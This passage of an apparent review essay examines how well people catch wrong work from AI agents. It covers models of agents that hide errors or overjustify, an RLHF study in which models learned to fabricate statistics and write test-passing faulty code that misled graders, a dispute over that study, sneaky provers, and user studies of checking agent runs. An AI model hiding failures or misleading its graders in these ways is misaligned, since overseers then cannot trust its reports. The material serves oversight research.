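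After a hidden failure, the evaluator sees a log that mentions only the drivers. The agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks both equally likely values the run at −2, which is 3 points too high. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 points, more than the 3.5 for honest logging, and the agent learns to hide them. Honest logging scores higher only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

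In the example of overjustification, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then try to install NumPy, a package of mathematical functions. Success brings the total to 6 and failure brings it to 0. A successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can request a detailed log that proves the success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, which subtracts, say, 1 point. The table assumes an even chance of success in both examples. In the NumPy example, it also assumes the evaluator believes that a log with no message means success only 10% of the time.

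| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA: install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| CUDA: stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| NumPy: install, normal log | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| NumPy: install, detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| NumPy: skip it | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to produce the detailed log. The evaluator no longer underestimates the agent's work, but gets half a point less than from a quiet installation. No level of trust in silent logs makes the quiet installation look best, because skipping NumPy leaves the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure. For example, if the evaluator believes that a silent log means success 90% of the time, skipping NumPy looks worth 5.5 points, and the agent learns to skip it.

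Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which each state always produces the same observation. If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, the former must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof allows the evaluator's beliefs to be almost anything, but it relies on other assumptions about how the evaluator judges:

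- The evaluator has fixed preferences and judges each run by its expected value under those beliefs.
- The evaluator prefers the run with the higher apparent value more often the larger the difference, according to a fixed formula (Boltzmann rationality), and gives unlimited comparisons.
- The evaluator doesn't know exactly how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know, and who also understood the environment perfectly, would estimate its average value correctly even without a log.

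The two examples also assume that the evaluator considers only explanations that fit the log. Lang and colleagues call their model of the evaluator unrealistic, partly because nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex run. They still expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. A later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), models beliefs about features of a run instead. The experiments in the 2024 paper used a simulated evaluator, so they confirm the calculations but do not test people.

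The model also leaves out the agent's report of its work. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, and they set aside cases where an agent tells people about its results, such as an assistant that assures its user that investments are growing when they aren't. A false report could make the problem worse, because the agent could change what the evaluator believes without changing the log.

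When graders observe only part of an agent's work, their error rates have a minimum that care can't reduce. Suppose 40% of false reports come with the same evidence as true ones, and the grader accepts 90% of the true reports that look like this. The grader must then accept 90% of the matching false reports too, so the false acceptance rate is at least 36%, even if the grader catches every other false report. More time or expertise may change how readily the grader accepts such reports, but only further evidence can separate the true ones from the false. If developers train the agent on these verdicts, the share of false reports that are indistinguishable from true ones may grow. If it reached 60% and the grader still accepted 90% of such reports, the minimum would be 54%.

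A grader can also miss evidence that was available. P5 could have checked the shopping cart in the browser's live view, so the economics of checking explains that error better than partial observation does. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing graders with and without a live view, and recording how many of those with one look at it.

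## Experiments with a time limit

Even a grader with all the evidence needs time to review it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people the evidence and a few minutes, and measured how often they accepted wrong work from a language model. The study is indirect evidence, because people graded answers and short programs, not agents' reports of their work. But it checked their grades against a ground truth and compared the same model before and after training.

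### How the grading worked

For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging just under 4,000 words. For each question, they kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. A model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The grader saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The 35 graders came from Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

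The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests per problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

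A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests. The right answer to a question was the one most readers chose after reading the passage without a time limit, so the reading task in effect compared hurried readers with unhurried ones.

The researchers hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming. After ten practice items, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or made too many mistakes, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. Blind agreement leads graders to accept wrong answers, so an unselected group would probably have accepted more of them than these graders did.

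Graders rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, and the rest, including 50% ("unsure"), counted as rejection. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. In the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. A programmer with an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

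### False acceptance before and after training

For each of 250 questions per dataset, people graded one output from the model before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and one from after it. No grader saw the same question twice or knew which version had produced an output. Training used automatic rewards instead of human grades. One reading model learned from a reward model, which is a system trained to predict human judgments. That reward model had been fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. Another reading model learned from a general reward model based on users' preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model received a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because graders in a pilot had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own per program.

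| | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were wrong | Change in outputs approved | Implied change in right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | about −10 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | about +2 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | about 0 |

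Training barely changed how often the models were right, but graders approved more of the output. The graders' false acceptance rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if no wrong output had become more convincing. Suppose graders accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. A model that gets equal numbers of both wrong has a false acceptance rate of 40%. If training then teaches it to answer the easy questions correctly, its only wrong answers are to hard questions, and the rate rises to 60%. Comparing the same questions removes this effect. The reading task had only two options, so on these questions both versions must have picked the same wrong one and differed only in their arguments.

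The sampling plan implies that this restriction leaves only about 100 questions per dataset. With 100 verdicts, a rate of 41% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. An increase as large as the one in the reading task would still be unlikely by chance. The programming result is weaker because it depends on ten people. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

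Did the graders become less able to tell right from wrong, or just readier to accept? The last column of the table helps to answer this, and it follows from the two columns before it. Accepting one more wrong output raises the approval rate and the error rate equally. Accepting one more right output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate by the same amount. If the share of right outputs stays the same, the change in approval minus the change in errors is therefore

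2*p* × (change in the share of right outputs accepted),

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right, about half in the reading task. Graders accepted many more wrong outputs and hardly any more right ones, so their discrimination fell. With the task-specific reward, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Graders put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the economic account of checking, a persuasive report does harm by making the grader stop early, but here false acceptance rose even though the time limit largely removed that choice.

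The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with figures for how much open access would add to national economies. The paper classes these figures as fabricated. One grader agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

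The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests a grader typically ran. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops, so graders relied more on their tests. In one case, the grader accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% but had a fault that was easy to find in a small function.

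Confidence rose along with acceptance. Readers more often gave 100% confidence to wrong answers. Programmers mostly gave 75% confidence to wrong programs, even though the pay scheme favoured claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how hard it is to be sure a program has no bugs.

In a test on 160 of the 250 questions, false acceptance rose much less when the researchers instead rewarded a model only for being right. This suggests that flaws in the rewards caused much of the damage, so it matters whether ordinary training has the same flaws.

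### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that this training was not ordinary. They had planned to build on the study and found problems in its code that the original paper doesn't mention.

During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each prompt, while the average passage alone has about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it judged in 86–88% of cases that the shortened one no longer settled the question. The reading model therefore usually lacked the information needed to work out the right answer. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but no passage, so it couldn't identify the right answer either. Training could still make the arguments sound more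 convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, so something other than pressure to satisfy graders could explain the unreadable programs.

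Chandna and colleagues then tried to repeat one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. The original code reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They next gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern didn't return. The cut passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the answers, but changing the model or the prompts must also have contributed to the different result. They didn't test those two changes separately. Each run took eight large graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget was limited.

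This replication, which used no human graders, did not reproduce the finding that training raises the reward without raising accuracy. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must broadly learn to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so failing to replicate that first step undermines the claim about people too. Their argument is reasonable, but their corrected model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers.

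In their reply, the original researchers defended the flaws as part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision, because a hurried person can't check a long passage either. They added that common training software shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had not instructed the model to deceive people or deliberately rewarded it for doing so, and they still described the effect as unintended.

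The argument about hurried people is only partly convincing. The study's graders had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they could check what the reward model could not. The paper also presented its method as a standard form of RLHF, and few developers would train a model on questions it usually can't answer. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing, at least for reading. The case is less clear for programming, because the missing text affected fewer problems and Chandna and colleagues did not train a corrected model.

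A fault in the training code doesn't change whether an answer was wrong or whether a person accepted it. Given three minutes, experienced readers accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with these arguments, although most had learned to spot poor arguments well enough to pass the selection stage. The rates from before RLHF, 41–47% for answers and 30% for programs, don't depend on the disputed training.

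Those rates come from particular outputs of small, old models. The two models that Wen and colleagues trained, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had seven billion parameters each and are far weaker than the agents that now produce work reports. A stronger model may make fewer errors and argue better for the ones it makes, and the study can't show how that would affect false acceptance. The outputs in the study also contained no claims about actions, such as which files the model had opened or which tests it had run.

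### Clearer solutions under the same limit

Training can also make output easier to grade. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this a few months earlier with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it was told to be helpful and with incorrect ones when it was told to be "sneaky". After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it learned from the tricks that had fooled the previous verifier.

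The game has two goals, which correspond to the two kinds of grading error. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to fool it, so its false acceptance rate is zero. Kirchner and colleagues looked for improvement in both, since neither people nor models are perfect.

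The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They were told that they might not have time to read everything and should guess if necessary. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. After excluding four people whose verdicts were no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 verdicts.

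A prover trained only to get the right answer became very good at mathematics, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the untrained model's solutions, and far more of them were correct. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

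Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in later rounds. One late example calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides wrongly, getting 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it buys four gallons instead of three. A reader in a hurry can easily miss this because every other step is sound. But the human evidence for the trend comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have learned or grown tired, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The pilot also allowed a minute per solution, compared with 45 seconds in the main experiment, but the two used different people and solutions, so comparing them wouldn't show the effect of the extra time.

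The main experiment shows that whether 45 seconds is enough can depend on how the report is written. In Lijo's model of checking, writing that halves the average time needed to find an error helps as much as doubling the time limit.

### What more time would change

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues varied the time limit, so their error rates don't show how many mistakes were due to haste. Lijo's formula gives a prediction to test. Suppose graders accept every answer in which they haven't found a fault, and the time needed to find one follows Lijo's exponential curve. A false acceptance rate of 41.0% after three minutes then implies that finding the fault takes 3.4 minutes on average, and a rate of 65.1% implies 7.0 minutes, which would mean that training roughly doubled the time needed. Graders would need just over six minutes to get back to 41%, the rate before training,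 and with half an hour they would accept about 1% of the wrong answers.

The prediction that extra time will help is wrong if graders accept an argument because it has convinced them. Someone who is satisfied after two minutes may gain nothing from another 20. To tell whether graders accept arguments because they run short of time or because they are convinced, researchers would have to give some of them much more time with the same arguments.

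The questions themselves are easier with more time. In *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), five people answered each question after 40 seconds with the passage, plus five more seconds to choose among four options. Most of these hurried readers were wrong on half of the 6,737 questions. When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions with no time limit, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of the sample, and on 89.1% of the sampled questions that most hurried readers had got wrong.

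This gap exaggerates the general effect of time, because Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right, and discarded questions without an agreed answer. Still, it shows that three minutes was a severe limit for the material Wen and colleagues' graders worked on. An unhurried reader who ignored the argument and read the passage would seldom have accepted a wrong answer. But Pang and colleagues' readers saw no arguments from a model, so their results don't show whether unhurried readers would have ignored one.

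An experiment on judging news headlines gives cleaner evidence on time. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 American participants judge 16 true and 16 false headlines each. About half were randomly assigned a limit of six seconds per headline, and the rest had no limit. The study measured discrimination, or how well people told true headlines from false ones, separately from their tendency to call headlines true. The limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and the estimate of discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, but hardly changed the tendency to call headlines true. For unfamiliar headlines, these estimates correspond to accepting about 18% of false headlines with the limit, compared with 13% without it, and about 60% of true ones, compared with 63%.

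The effect is small, but the six-second limit took little time away from a typical judgment, since people in a pilot without a limit had taken a median of 6.9 seconds. People also had little to check in a headline. They judged headlines mainly by what they already knew and how plausible the headlines seemed, whereas someone grading an agent's work can open files and rerun tests. Time may therefore matter more for graders of agents, provided they use it for such checks.

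Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a memory task, then revised their answers with no time limit or memory task. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people accepted fewer false headlines. Their judgments of true headlines seem to have changed little. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the memory task was removed too.

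Very short time limits also make judgments that involve no text less accurate. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with limits ranging from two to ten seconds. Their d-prime was lower at two and four seconds than at ten. At two seconds, they correctly judged only 58% of the pairs showing different people, while accuracy on matching pairs looked much the same at every limit. This would be the more dangerous pattern for grading, because missing a mismatch resembles accepting a false report. However, the difference between the two kinds of pair was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and matching faces has little in common with checking an agent's work.

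*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure (2023)* starts from the hypothesis that hurried people rely too much on AI advice when they see it before deciding, but not necessarily when they must first give their own answer. Answering first slows people down, and earlier research had found that it reduces over-reliance. A person grading an agent's work normally reads the agent's report first, so the hypothesis implies that graders are especially vulnerable to time pressure. A supervisor could test this by inspecting the result before opening the report.

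No experiment appears to have varied the time people have to grade an agent's report of its own work. The Magentic-UI study, in which people checked an agent's runs, set a soft deadline of five minutes but did not compare different limits. An experiment comparing limits would need to assign them at random, give every group the same true and false reports, and include a group with no limit.

Records of how long graders happened to take can't replace randomly assigning time limits, because difficult work takes longer to grade and also produces more errors. Slower grading can therefore look like worse grading, even if every grader would benefit from more time. Wen and colleagues' programmers, for example, spent an average of 18 seconds longer on programs from the trained model and made more mistakes on them, but the extra time is not a plausible cause of the mistakes.

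## People checking a finished agent run

In the experiments closest to grading an agent's report, people return to a finished run and decide whether its answer is right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies using Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. They first watched people use the agent, then tried three ways of summarising a finished run, and finally compared a new display with the existing one.

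### Errors people missed while using the agent

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check an agent while busy with other things. The mistaken food order was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the easiest task. Another task was to save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file. Five of ten attempts produced an incorrect list, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetizer section, although its heading was in view.

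The remaining task had the worst results. Participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of these six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer.

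Ten wrong results out of twelve is a measure of the person and the agent together, so it isn't a false acceptance rate. A participant who spotted the estimated price but couldn't fix the answer counts the same as one who never looked. The closest figure to a detection rate is three participants out of six, and six is far too few to generalise from.

Some participants also accepted flaws they had seen. P1 noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called this "probably good enough". P9 saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted the answer anyway.

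### Three summaries of a finished run

Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by browser agents, averaging about 12 steps each, and judged that a reader needed only about three steps per run to trace or verify the result.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display was a short text that justified the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* was a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

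Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished runs with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and repeated the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent falsely claimed in the log that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed the requirement as met. Participants could see the full log beside the summaries.

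| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. They don't establish that a checklist is better than a flowchart, because each display came with its own tasks, and some wrong answers are easier to recognise than others. Even with identical tasks, the margin of error on the 26-point gap would be about as large as the gap. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. The extra reading may have helped them more than the checklist did.

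Participants could also answer "Insufficient information to confirm". During the study, the researchers realised that this was a defensible reply to some questions, and the first author decided which ones before the analysis. It counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display, so all the errors there were acceptances, and the false acceptance rate was 48%. It counted as an error for one wrong answer in each of the other displays, so some errors there may have been this reply rather than acceptances, and the false acceptance rate was at most 61% with the flowchart and 35% with the specification.

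### The controlled study

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve new people and gave them all the same eight finished runs, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI log and four with a new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface attached the checklist to the log, so clicking a requirement brought up the matching text and screenshot. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met the requirement, again according to the agent's own account.

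Participants could use the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, and a researcher gently reminded anyone who didn't notice. Participants then judged the answer right or wrong and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The paper reports overall accuracy of 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one. It doesn't give separate error rates, but they can be calculated from its other averages. Each interface received 48 verdicts, so 35 were correct with the old one. Confidence ratings are whole numbers, and they averaged 3.64 for wrong answers accepted with the old interface. Eleven ratings can have that average (40 divided by 11), but ten or twelve can't, which suggests that 11 wrong answers were accepted. The paper's other averages are consistent with that count.

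| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence in right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers rejected | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Time taken to accept a wrong answer | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
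| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

With the old interface, these counts give a d-prime (how well graders told right answers from wrong ones) of about 1.5 and a criterion of −0.64, so graders leaned towards acceptance. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, that criterion is best for a grader who expects about 28% of answers to be wrong, but half were wrong. Participants may have overestimated the agent's reliability on these questions, or may have been reluctant to reject an answer unless they could point to a definite fault.

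Twenty-four verdicts are too few for a precise estimate. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 28% to 65% for the false acceptance rate and from about 0.6 to 2.4 for d-prime. The uncertainty is larger than that because the verdicts come from only twelve people and four wrong answers. A different four wrong answers could have given a very different rate. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

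People accepted the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces, but the data are compatible with the new interface changing the false acceptance rate by about 28 points in either direction. The data also don't show that the new interface helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With the usual correction for perfect scores, d-prime rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but the whole increase comes from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface, with confidence ratings of 1 and 2 out of 7.

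The rise in confidence is the more worrying result. With the old interface, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, by 1.4 points on the scale, so an organisation could have asked for a second look at every hesitant acceptance. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The samples are small here too. Each average for falsely accepted answers comes from eleven ratings, and the 95% interval for the increase in confidence begins at about zero.

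The clearest benefit that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report is that people rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the interval for this effect also includes zero. People weren't hasty when they accepted wrong answers, since with the old interface they spent more than four minutes on average before doing so, compared with about three and a half minutes before accepting a right answer.

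### The reasons people gave

Participants also wrote down why they accepted or rejected each answer. In the study of the three summaries, the most prominent reason for accepting a wrong answer, given by six of the twelve people, was that the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. P4 thought the process looked "quite reasonable" and could imagine working in a similar way.

A sensible procedure is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent can follow a good plan but carry out one step badly. A summary that lists the steps looks the same either way. Five people gave a sensible procedure as their reason for trusting right answers. Looking at the procedure did help when a step was missing. For example, P3 rejected a list of hikes recommended by parents because the agent had never opened the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children.

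Four people accepted wrong answers because they could see evidence for them. P3 wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But the evidence came from the path the agent had taken, so it couldn't show anything outside that path. In the controlled study, one question asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named only Susan Wagner, while the benchmark's answer lists her and two others. A grader who confirmed that Wagner qualified would have found nothing wrong.

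Claims that something doesn't exist are even harder to check. One task was to find Isabelle Adjani's highest-rated film under two hours on a particular streaming service. The agent reported that no film met the criteria, but the benchmark's answer is *Nosferatu the Vampyre*. No screenshot can confirm that a search was complete. P5 said they could check only individual facts and trusted the agent to have searched everywhere.

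In the controlled study, people often checked the parts where they could be certain. Nine of the twelve checked calculations and four compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere in the process. In the aquarium task, an agent that estimates the youth price can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the saving wrong. To catch that error, a grader has to check where each number came from.

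Some graders didn't open all the screenshots for a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. Participants wrote these explanations after giving their verdicts, so the explanations may be justifications more than causes. Still, they suggest that many graders judged whether the run looked competent instead of testing whether its answer was true.

### Giving people live evidence

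Zhang and colleagues suspected that people check poorly because they only read about what the agent did. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages the agent's answer depends on. HANSEL then opens these as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters kept and the relevant parts highlighted. A user who sees that the agent searched for flats in the wrong town can change the town on that page.

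Fourteen people from a university each checked eight finished runs, four with HANSEL and four with a chat interface that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both included the step-by-step log. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had to submit the correct answer, either by keeping the agent's or by changing it, rather than mark the agent's answer right or wrong. The time limit was five minutes.

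When the agent was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 60.7% of trials with the chat interface and 67.9% with HANSEL, which works out to 17 and 19 of 28 trials. When the agent was right, they ended with the right answer in 89.3% of trials with chat and 96.4% with HANSEL (25 and 27 of 28). The difference between the interfaces across all trials was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.29).

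A participant could notice an error and fail to correct it within five minutes, so none of these figures is a detection rate. But anyone who accepted a wrong answer must have submitted it, so the false acceptance rate was at most 39% with the chat interface and 32% with HANSEL. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer when the agent was right must have rejected the agent's answer, so the false rejection rate was 11% with the chat interface and 4% with HANSEL.

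The limit of 39% is somewhat lower than the 46% in the Magentic-UI study, but the errors were also different. In HANSEL's wrong runs, the agent had chosen a forum post that wasn't the latest or the most discussed, picked a product that wasn't the cheapest, or searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A person can see such a mistake by opening the page and checking the sort order or the location, but few people could tell from a single page that a list of Apple's directors is incomplete.

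Screen recordings show that in 40 of the 42 trials where people got the right answer with the chat interface, they left it to look at websites themselves. In ten, they went straight to the browser and redid the task without starting from the agent's answer. With HANSEL, they left the interface in only half of the 46 successful trials. Successful checks took 168 seconds on average with the chat interface and 130 seconds with HANSEL, and people rated the effort lower with HANSEL. Checking with the chat interface was accurate partly because it meant redoing work that users had hoped to avoid by using an agent.

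As in the Magentic-UI study, confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. It went from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale (*p* < 0.001). Some people used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own research. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right.

HANSEL's selection of evidence would also leave out an abandoned search that pointed to a better answer. The language model is instructed to drop abandoned searches and repeated information, and to keep what a reader needs to trace the answer, whether or not that evidence shows the answer is correct. The selection contained 86% of the pages that Zhang and colleagues annotated as relevant, so a user who relies on it sees a fairly complete case for the answer.

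### From checking to noticing to repairing

In the largest of the newer experiments, by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. Participants could edit the code, so their task was less like grading a report than the one in the Magentic-UI study. But the researchers recorded what participants did before they handed over the code, so we can see at what point checking failed.

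In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the compulsory automatic test. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They didn't recognise what the evidence meant in five of these 35 cases, but they recognised the defect in the other 30 and repaired it in 26. Two more defects were repaired in other ways.

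One task shows the difference between a generic check and a useful one. The agent had to compute a club member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges might not reveal the error. Testing with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The counts also separate missed errors from failed repairs. Participants recognised the defect in 32 of 71 cases, including the two repaired by other routes, and handed over the agent's faulty code without noticing the defect in the other 39 (55%). Counting all 43 unresolved defects as missed would have put the rate at 61%. Excluding failed repairs would also lower HANSEL's upper limits, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many participants noticed an error and couldn't fix it.

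After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect when they looked. Practice may explain part of the gain, though one participant's comment suggests that suspicion may also have contributed. P42 had been sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and concluded that there might be a trap in the questions.

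Human graders can also be given a second agent to help them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), people looked for planted errors in a research agent's work. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could use an audit agent, a separate system that could search the complete record of the research and rerun analyses. The proportion of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high among participants with the audit agent as among those without it.

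This ratio is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. If the unaided participants found very little, those who found nine times as much could still have missed many errors. In a separate test without human graders, an automatic auditor identified planted errors with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, of 96.5%. The participants who had an audit agent may therefore have been passing on what it found. Their result is good news for review as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge, and it doesn't show whether they would notice when the auditor is wrong.

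*Atlas* (2026) asked people to review completed research runs, using either a chat interface or chat with a visual display, and to rate statements such as whether they could tell which choices the agent had made. It did not measure errors. The Magentic-UI and HANSEL results show that such ratings can't stand in for accuracy, because an interface can make people feel that they understand a run without making them noticeably better at finding its errors.

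### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

The participants in all three Magentic-UI studies worked in technology and knew about AI agents, while most of HANSEL's participants didn't use the agent mode of AI tools. Neither group represents the public, and the studies are too small and too different for a comparison to show the effect of experience.

Participants probably also made more effort than people usually do. In HANSEL, a researcher was present throughout and had told participants to submit correct answers. In the controlled Magentic-UI study, many participants redid the task in the browser, which may partly explain why the two interfaces gave such similar accuracy. Several told the researchers that they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially for something unimportant. This suggests that people accept more wrong answers at work than they did in these experiments.

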